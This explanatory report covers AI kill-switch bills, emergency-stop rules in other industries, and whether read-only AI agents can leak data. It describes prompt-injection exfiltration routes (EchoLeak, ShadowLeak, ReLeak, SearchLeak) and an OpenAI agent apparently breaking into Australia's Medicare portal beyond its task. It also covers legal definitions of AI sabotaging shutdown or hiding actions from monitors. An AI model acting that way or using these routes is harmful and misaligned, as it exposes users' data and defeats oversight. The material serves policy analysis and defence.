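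The bill also lists graduated measures for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk. The company could slow the model down, limit access or computing power, disable a particular capability, suspend the system, shut it down, or move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill tells DHS only to consider requiring these measures, although Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* presents several of them as things companies would have to be able to do. DHS must also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

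DHS could order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
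- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

The bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened, so a credible risk alone isn't enough. The incident can come before any damage, such as when a system hides something from its monitors. One supporter quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the power more broadly, saying the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

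The delays could still be long, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident and DHS would then have to consult before issuing an order. The bill sets no deadline for carrying out the halt. It also doesn't require a company to use its own switch before it receives an order, although DHS's rules might. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its operating data, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied.

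Fines could reach $2 million a day for violating the Act and $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. Companies could avoid a penalty for minor violations and technical defects by correcting them within 30 days of discovery.

### What the bill leaves out of its definitions

The bill's definitions don't depend on whether a system can write data or only read it. A chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that moves money between bank accounts are both covered if their cost and revenue are high enough. The incidents the bill covers don't depend on write access either. A read-only agent can hide its actions from a monitor, and one that gives fatal medical advice could cause ten deaths without changing any records. DHS could take an agent's permissions into account when it updates the definitions, but the bill doesn't require it to.

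The bill exempts only organisations that operate a system, or offer it to others, solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. This exemption seems to add little, because an organisation that earns $500 million a year from a system is unlikely to offer it solely for non-commercial use. It would matter more if DHS lowered the revenue threshold.

A more awkward gap is that the bill may not cover the event its sponsors give as a reason for it. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. But covered incidents must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI hadn't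 released.

DHS could argue that the test effectively ended once the agents reached another company's servers. The definition of red-teaming supports this argument because it requires a controlled environment. But "other structured testing" is undefined, so OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of such testing. The bill would be clearer if it excluded only incidents that stayed inside the test environment.

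In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of that Congress. That may help a bill sponsored by one of the party's leaders, but the new majority hasn't settled on an approach to AI.

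### California's veto and its second look

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability two years earlier, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required the largest developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". *The Law of Stop* explains that this shutdown would have covered the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative the developer controlled. It would not have covered a copy that a customer had modified and was running independently.

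SB 1047 would have required developers to state in advance when they would use the shutdown and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. It also went beyond H.R. 9917 by applying during training and extending the shutdown duty to the operators of computing clusters. But it didn't give the government the power to order a running system to stop. H.R. 9917 would be the first US proposal to do that.

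Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after several of the largest AI developers opposed it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53, which he signed the following year, as a compromise that asked developers for transparency but left out regulatory control. On 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, he signed an executive order that brought the idea back.

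According to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026), the order told state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory switch is feasible for the most advanced models. The order doesn't require anyone to install one. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the agencies were also to consider having independent experts continually verify that the switch worked. H.R. 9917, by contrast, provides for verification only after DHS has ordered a company to act.

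*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), published five days after the order, refers to "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'". This overstates the order's effect, because the order only calls for a kill switch to be studied. Even if the agencies recommend one, developers would not have to build it unless the legislature passed a law requiring it.

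Like SB 1047, the order concerns the models of large developers, so neither would impose a new duty on a mid-sized company that runs its own agent on someone else's model. A third California proposal, the PAUSE Act, would have suspended a companion chatbot's replies during a user's crisis, but it didn't become law.

### Two other bills in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of the American proposals that starts from AI agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced it on 9 September 2026. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* reports that the act would direct NIST to write national standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling the AI agents on an organisation's network. Gottheimer wants organisations to be able to cut off an agent's access "the second something looks wrong".

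This approach doesn't depend on the developer's size or the agent's permissions. It would start by finding agents that employees or outside suppliers have installed without the organisation's knowledge, a problem that a shutdown duty on model developers doesn't address. But the bill would produce NIST standards and guidelines, which are normally voluntary, and the sponsors' descriptions don't include a duty to fit agents with a stop.

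It is unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it in mid-September among bills that lawmakers had announced but not yet introduced. A few days later, IANS reported that they had introduced it, and CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill* says the two lawmakers had partnered to introduce it. An announcement is weak evidence that a bill has been introduced. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer announced another bill, on government reviews of new models, on 18 September but didn't introduce it with Lawler until 10 November.

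Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. WLRN reports that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could stop dangerous work before any incident, which H.R. 9917's emergency orders couldn't do, but suspending development doesn't necessarily stop an agent that a customer is already running.

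Its main duties depend on what a system can do. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that companies training the most capable models would have to publish safety information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. Companies that only use AI tools from other suppliers would have the lightest requirements. Sorting by model ability, like sorting by developer size, reveals little about what a particular agent can reach.

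The bill could also affect California's plans. Broadband Breakfast reports that, as introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Newsom's order covers all three, along with a kill switch, which isn't among the obligations the bill would block. Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

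| US proposal | Who or what it covers | What it provides for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Largest developers and operators of computing clusters | Capability for a full shutdown | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Companies above the cost and revenue thresholds | Four stopping capabilities, and federal orders after an incident | In House committee |
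| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Mainly developers of the most capable models | Federal power to suspend development | In House committee; Trahan is revising it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agents on organisations' networks | NIST standards for finding and controlling agents | Announced; reports conflict on formal introduction |
| California executive order | Most advanced models | A study of whether to require a switch | Signed; agencies' report was due on 16 November |

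### What the sorting criteria miss

In the EU, whether a system must be stoppable depends on how it is used. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it would depend on the developer's scale. Korea and Vietnam make intervention depend on an incident or an immediate danger. An agent can have extensive freedom and access without meeting any of these conditions.

A wholesaler with 300 employees might give an agent control of its purchasing. The agent would use an administrator's account to choose suppliers, place orders and pay for them overnight, and a manager would check the results once a week. Purchasing isn't one of the EU's high-risk uses. The wholesaler didn't develop the model and doesn't sell access to it, so H.R. 9917 would apply only to the model's supplier, and only if that supplier was large enough. If the agent paid a fraudster $80,000, Korea's emergency power wouldn't apply because nobody's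 life was in danger, and the loss might be too small to count as a serious incident in Vietnam. The wholesaler would have good reasons to install a stop, but none of these laws would clearly require one.

Sorting systems by use misses this agent because an agent with enough access can do a lot of damage through ordinary business tasks. Sorting by developer scale puts the duty on a company that can switch off the model but can't see whether a particular order is a mistake. A power to demand a stop after an incident is of little use if nobody had to build a stop mechanism beforehand.

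None of these criteria exempts read-only agents as a class. A company that builds its own applicant-ranking agent without a stop will probably be breaking the law if it first puts the agent into use in the EU on or after 2 December 2027, even if the agent has no write access. A company might make this mistake by taking Gartner's levels to mean that an agent without write access needs no stop.

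## How do other industries decide which machines need an emergency stop?

Factories, stock exchanges and railways had rules for stopping machines or programs long before AI agents existed. Some of those rules include exemptions, and the reasons for them can help us judge whether read-only agents should be exempt too.

### Machines that a stop wouldn't make safer

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), usually known as the Machinery Directive, sets safety requirements for equipment such as presses and conveyor belts. Section 1.2.4.3 of its Annex I requires a machine to have at least one emergency stop device, so that people can avert "actual or impending danger". It exempts portable machines that the operator holds or guides by hand. It also exempts machines on which the device "would not lessen the risk", either because it wouldn't stop the machine sooner or because it wouldn't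 enable the special measures needed to deal with the danger.

A small bench machine might stop immediately when the operator presses its ordinary off switch. It doesn't need an emergency stop button that cuts the same power, because the button wouldn't stop it any sooner. A heavy drum might keep turning for a minute after losing power. If an emergency stop button could also apply a brake and stop the drum sooner, the manufacturer would have to fit one.

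The special measures matter when stopping the machine isn't enough. If two rollers have pulled in someone's sleeve, the person may need the rollers to reverse. An emergency device that reversed them would lessen the risk even if it stopped them no faster than the off switch. The directive requires the device to trigger such protective movements where necessary. So although the directive joins its two reasons with "or", a manufacturer shouldn't rely on stopping time alone, because the exception depends on whether the device would lessen the risk.

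This test depends on what a stop would achieve, regardless of the machine's size or power, and the exception doesn't mention how likely an accident is. The usual argument for exempting read-only AI agents is that they are low-risk. An exemption based on the directive's reasoning would instead have to argue that halting the agent wouldn't reduce the harm.

The exception for hand-held machines covers the whole class, regardless of what a stop would do on a particular machine. The class includes chainsaws, so it isn't low-risk. The directive gives no reason for the exception, but it's probably that the operator already has both hands on the machine and can switch it off without reaching. An exemption for all read-only agents would also cover a whole class, so it would need a reason that holds for every agent in it. Read-only access limits what an agent can change, but it doesn't put anyone in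 a position to halt the agent.

Machines that are exempt from having an emergency stop must still have an ordinary stop control. Section 1.2.4.1 requires one on every machine, and it must bring the machine safely to a complete stop and take priority over the start controls. The closest equivalent for an agent would be to let a user end a session in the ordinary way, without a separate emergency stop.

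Where the directive does require an emergency stop, it sets conditions that would suit software as well:

- people must be able to see the control and reach it quickly;
- it must work in every operating mode;
- it must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks;
- the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one;
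- it must back up the other safeguards and not replace them.

The European Commission says a split second can matter in an emergency, which affects the type, number and placement of a machine's stop buttons. It also says that EN ISO 13850:2006, a technical standard for emergency stops, excludes the same two groups of machines. The wording quoted above is from the 2006 directive. The EU has since adopted a replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), whose emergency stop clause is section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III.

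### Trading algorithms that act and those that only inform

A share-trading program is closer to an AI agent than a press is, because it sends instructions to other companies' systems and can't easily take them back. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use such programs to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they are connected to. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

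That second duty allows a firm to cancel one faulty program's orders and leave the rest in place. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures across several systems instead of a literal button. (ESMA is the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's financial regulators.) But a single decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately.

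The trading venue has its own stop. Under Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), it must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because the member's own systems can't delete them, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue's operator or a regulator has ordered a suspension. So a firm whose software has frozen can still get its orders withdrawn. The frameworks and laws on AI require few companies that run AI agents to have an equivalent arrangement with the services their agents use.

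The trading rules also come close to exempting algorithms that only give advice. ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017) states that using an algorithm only to inform a trader of an investment opportunity doesn't count as algorithmic trading, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic. A firm that used algorithms only in this way wouldn't need the kill functionality.

The exclusion is narrow. Macfarlanes, a London law firm, gives the legal definition in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*. Trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, or whether to place it, with limited or no human intervention. In February 2026 ESMA published a briefing on how supervisors should apply this definition. According to the copy on regalert.today, the rules still apply when a person is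 involved if an algorithm determines any parameter of the order for a purpose other than routing or post-trade processing. CMS, another law firm, reads the briefing the same way in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA calls the briefing non-binding.

If an AI agent tells a trader that airline shares look cheap, and she chooses the company, price and quantity, the agent has only informed her. If it proposes 5,000 shares at €12.40 and she clicks to accept, it has set two parameters, so under ESMA's interpretation this is algorithmic trading. It is less clear whether the rules apply if the agent has no connection to the trading system and she types in its figures herself. ESMA's wording suggests they do, because the agent determined the figures, but the phrase "limited or no human intervention" suggests they may not.

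On Gartner's scale, an agent that makes either kind of suggestion without write access is an advise agent, the second level. The trading rules therefore split that level by how much of the decision the agent leaves to the person.

An earlier draft of the technical standards, *RTS 6 Sept 2015* (2015), took a similar approach to testing. It would have excluded only "pure investment decision algorithms" whose orders people carry out manually. Its guiding principle was an algorithm's potential effect on the fair and orderly working of the market. Like the reason in the Machinery Directive, this principle is based on consequences, but the draft applied it to testing and not to the kill functionality.

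It is practical to leave informing algorithms out of Article 12 because the stop cancels orders and these algorithms send none. If a trader acts on an algorithm's bad tip, a stop may still cancel her order, because Article 12 covers unexecuted orders from individual traders as well as those from machines. At any firm that also trades algorithmically, the stop applies where orders leave the firm, regardless of who or what suggested them. Such firms will be common, since CMS reports that ESMA expects most firms authorised to trade on their own account to be using algorithms.

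### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-known failure to stop a trading program happened in the United States, before these EU rules existed. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

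Knight had installed new code on its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them out for execution, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched the old program on. The program originally had a check that stopped it once an order was filled, but Knight accidentally disabled the check in 2005 and didn't retest the program. When orders arrived with the setting switched on, the server therefore kept trading after they had been filled. It made four million trades, in 397 million shares, from 212 customer orders.

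From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The technology team then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old program on those servers too.

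Deciding to stop seems to have taken the longest of the three parts of stop latency. People could see something was wrong within minutes of the market opening, but the SEC found that Knight had no adequate procedures for responding to such incidents, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A faster switch would have made little difference while staff were still trying to repair the router.

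An automatic stop could have acted without them. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked it to any control that would block further orders. By the end, Knight had unintentionally bought a net total of about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold a net total of about $3.15 billion of others. If these positions had built up evenly and all passed through that account, they would have exceeded the limit in about a second.

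Disconnecting the router stopped new orders but left Knight with the positions on which it lost the money. A kill functionality like the EU's would have had the same limit, because it cancels only unexecuted orders. A stop can still reduce the risk considerably without undoing anything. Halting after five minutes would have left Knight with far fewer shares to get rid of.

### Who may stop an escalator, a plant or a train

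Trading firms have to decide for themselves who may order a halt. Other industries have settled this in different ways, which *The Law of Stop* attributes to differences in how easily people can see the danger and how safe it is to stop.

Anyone may press the emergency stop button on an escalator. The danger is visible and recognisable without training, and stopping is generally safe. Yet early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later. The transit authority ran a campaign to remind people about the buttons. When the same escalator caught another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two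 minutes. One case can't prove that the campaign worked, but the man's death shows that people may not use a stop button even when it is within reach.

Making the button more prominent also carries a risk. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Its escalators slowed over as much as 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) during an ordinary stop, but an emergency stop takes effect at once.

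A sudden stop at a chemical plant or refinery can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, because the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material. Cutting the power at the wrong moment could set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so engineers design a shutdown sequence in advance. Automatic systems carry it out when a measurement passes a set limit, and US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators".

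This creates a gap between the worker who notices a danger and the person who may act on it. California narrowed that gap for refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Any employee may now recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. But even trained staff can find it hard to recognise the danger. When high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, the operators attributed them to a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

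Stopping one train doesn't stop the others, so a train halted on the line becomes an obstacle for the one behind it. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard at the rear of a halted train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and clip small explosive charges to the rail. The driver of a following train had to stop when he heard a charge go off under it. If no other signal followed, he had to treat that as a danger signal.

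Whether passengers can stop a train now depends on where it is. On current carriages, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform so people can get off safely. This is sensible, but passengers may not know the alarm works this way. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response, and about thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track.

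The Machinery Directive requires that when a manufacturer designs several machines to work together, the emergency stop on one can also stop related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. Similarly, when an AI agent is stopped, other agents it has handed work to may keep running, but one company may not control them all. Perez argues that developers, users and infrastructure operators can each halt part of such a system, but none can halt the whole.

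A stop can also fail after it seems to have worked. On the night of 5 July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The train seemed safe because it wasn't moving, but with the engine off, the air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada's regulators responded with rules on securing trains after they have stopped. An AI agent's safe state may also depend on something that an emergency stop would switch off.

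### How far the comparison goes for read-only agents

The test of whether a stop would lessen the risk applies reasonably well to software. If an agent takes two seconds to summarise one file, nobody could halt it in time to change the result, so an emergency stop would add nothing. But a stop would help with an agent that works through a million files overnight, because halting it at midnight would leave most of them unread. This holds even if the two agents have identical permissions, so write access doesn't determine whether either one needs a stop.

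The trading rules support considering stops outside the agent. If the agent's output only informs a person, the useful stop may be one on that person's action, as long as she makes a real decision and there is still time to withdraw it.

A press or an escalator injures nobody else once it stops moving, but stopping a read-only agent may not end the harm. If the agent has already sent a confidential file to a stranger, the stranger can copy, sell or publish it for years. Stopping Knight's system couldn't undo its completed trades either, although Knight could sell the shares.

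An emergency stop can limit a leak even though it can't reverse one, just as the stop on a press prevents the next injury but can't undo the first. Stopping an agent after 50 files instead of 5,000 prevents most of the exposure. The machinery exception would fit only if the damage were already complete before a person or automatic monitor could act.

Leaks are also harder to notice than machine accidents. Anyone near an escalator can see a trapped rider, but an agent sending out data may look exactly like one doing its job. Giving every employee a stop button would help little if none of them could see a reason to press it. An automatic monitor might detect an unusual number of files leaving, much as a refinery's sensors detect pressure, but it would miss a single important file.

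A machine usually keeps the hazards it was built with, so its manufacturer can assess once whether an emergency stop would help. But an administrator can change an AI agent's hazards in a minute by connecting it to a new database or letting it fetch web pages. An agent that didn't need a stop when it could read only one folder might need one the next day, even if its model is the same and it still has no write access.

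## Can a read-only agent leak data, and would a stop help?

A read-only agent connected to the web can still leak company data. Read-only permissions keep it from changing a ledger or a mailbox, but they don't control where the information goes after the agent has read it.

### How reading sends data out

A program fetches a web page by sending the page's address to the server that stores it, and the address can contain almost any text. Suppose the accounts office uses the version of the invoice agent that only lists overdue invoices, and also lets it look up customers' websites. If the agent requests an address that ends in a customer's name and the amount owed, whoever runs the server can read both in its records, even if no such page exists. The ledger's permissions can't prevent this, because they control only what the agent does to the ledger.

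Images can carry data in the same way. If an assistant's answer includes an image stored on another server, the user's browser usually requests it automatically. A web search sends the search terms to the search company, and a call to an outside translation tool sends it the text. An outbound channel is any path by which information can leave an agent's environment. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the ways a tool could send data out "almost limitless" and includes links that an agent merely offers for the user to click.

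An administrator who checks only for write permission will miss most of these channels. This is usually harmless, since a search for something like a supplier's phone number reveals very little. It becomes dangerous when an outsider can influence what the agent puts in its requests.

### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, which the agent wrongly treats as instructions. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. A language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of an email as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably use the source of each part to determine which to follow. The same injected instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because models don't respond identically every time.

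Prompt injection harms the user, who may only have asked for a summary of their email. People often confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a chatbot to produce something its developer has forbidden, mostly embarrassing the developer. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as someone else's problem.

He uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes theft possible:

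- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside.

Write permission isn't on the list. The agent that only lists overdue invoices already has private data, because it reads the whole ledger. If the office also lets it read customers' emails, it has untrusted content, and if it can look up websites, it has an outbound channel. Both additions look minor, and the agent is still read-only with them.

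Gartner's conditions for an observe agent don't clearly rule out such a leak. An inbox counts as a defined source, even though anyone can email text to it. A leak would break the condition that only the person who asked sees the output, but a company could claim to meet that condition without ever checking whether the agent's answers can load external images.

A stricter test comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

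- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties without starting a new session shouldn't run autonomously, and needs a person's approval or another reliable check. The third property covers both changing data and communicating externally, so an agent that can fetch any web page has it, as does one that can delete files. Gartner's levels separate those two agents by write access.

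Meta's examples show how a developer might remove one property. A travel assistant has to search the web and know the user's personal details, so Meta would have the user confirm every booking and limit the agent to addresses returned by trusted sources. The agent then couldn't write private details into an address of its own. A research agent that browses freely would run without access to private data. An agent can also switch between configurations. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Instructions it picked up while browsing might still mislead it, but it couldn't send out what it read afterwards.

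Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. The rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and a user may approve a warning without reading it.

### Leaks in assistants that mainly read

Security researchers have repeatedly found this combination in widely used products. In January 2025, Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a user's work emails, chats and files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the flaw could expose any data Copilot had gathered to produce an answer, and that Microsoft finished its patch in May. Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak*, reports that an outsider could exploit the flaw with a single email and no login. The attack got past several defences, including a classifier Microsoft had built to detect prompt injection.

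The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the attack Aim demonstrated could extract internal memos and strategy documents with no visible sign to users or administrators. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

ShadowLeak was a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches many sources and writes a report. Radware (2025), the security company that found the flaw, showed that an unopened email could make the agent send out sensitive data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* explains that the attack worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail and asked it for sources from the web. Those two conditions completed the trifecta, although the agent's job was only to read and report.

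The data left directly from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored every connection on its own network would have found nothing unusual. Radware sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming its customers, but it is right that they can't monitor traffic inside OpenAI's cloud. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the patch to early August, and OpenAI told Radware about the fix on 3 September.

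Copilot could still leak data after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to extract data from it, found by the security company Cato Networks. The attacks again began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. The data could leave through an image address, a link in a saved file, or code that Copilot ran (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

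Only the image route would clearly apply to a strictly read-only agent. The second route required Copilot to save a file and the third required it to run code, and an administrator could withhold both abilities. The ability to display answers is harder to withhold, because the user would then get nothing from the agent.

All of these cases were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that an assistant can leak data but not how often it happens. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, since a customer might have had no way of noticing a leak.

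### The Medicare portal

An agent can also do harm by reading data it has no right to see, even without an attacker. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

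OpenAI later told the government that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of the portal's program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file and read it back, although the task called only for reading and the portal presumably gave visitors no permission to create files. Read-only permissions restrain an agent only as long as it can't exploit a flaw in the system that enforces them.

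The break-in seems to have done little direct damage, but it took much longer to disclose than to carry out. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the access |
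|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | News had reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials | 92 |
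| 24 September | The government announced the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By the time it recorded the incident, the run had presumably been over for weeks. An emergency stop could have limited the access only during that hour in June, and nobody is known to have noticed anything then.

The portal's owners might have blocked the agent if they had detected it. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach, and criticised OpenAI for its delay in notifying the government. The four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email mattered even though the agent had finished, because anyone else could still find the flaw. The email then sat for almost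 36 hours in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

### How many records a stop can save

The value of a stop depends on how fast the data is leaving and how soon someone notices. Here is an illustrative case. An agent with access to 300,000 customer records reads a malicious email and starts sending the records to a stranger at a rate of 200 a minute. Detection takes 15 minutes, the decision to halt takes five, and halting takes one, so the stop latency is 21 minutes:

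records exposed = 200 × 21 = 4,200

If nobody discovers the leak until a full day has passed, the figure is much higher:

records exposed = 200 × 1,440 = 288,000

A stop after 21 minutes therefore protects 283,800 more people than discovery after a day. As with the invoice emails, faster detection would help more than a faster switch. Cutting detection to five minutes would protect another 2,000 records, while a one-second switch would protect only about 197.

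A circuit breaker could act sooner than a person. If the company set a limit of 500 records an hour, the breaker would fire after two and a half minutes. That limit might suit an agent that answers questions about individual customers, but an agent that compiles monthly reports from the whole database would trip it every time. For the reporting agent, the company would have to raise the limit or measure something else, such as the amount of data going to unfamiliar servers.

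The multiplication works only until the data runs out. If *N* is the number of records the agent can reach, *r* is the number it leaks each minute and *L* is the stop latency in minutes, then:

records exposed = the smaller of *N* and *r* × *L*

With only 2,000 records within reach, the leak finishes in ten minutes. A stop at 21 minutes then saves none of them.

In the extreme case, a leak takes a single request. In 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search that could expose emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that a safeguard cleaned up Copilot's answer once it was complete, but the request carrying the data had already left. A manager with a stop button would also have been too late. A breaker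 that counted records wouldn't have fired either if the stolen item was a single login code.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers and found no evidence of malicious use. If someone had stolen a login code this way, the account's owner might still have been able to cancel it before the thief used it, which would have limited the harm without stopping the agent.

In tests of one of the ReLeak routes, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation with Copilot had ended, according to Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты*, a Russian summary of Cato's findings. Copilot had already saved a file, and a background process at Microsoft sent the data out while handling that file. Stopping the agent at that point would not have prevented the leak. Someone who knew about the file could perhaps have deleted it in time, but the user had no reason to look for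 it.

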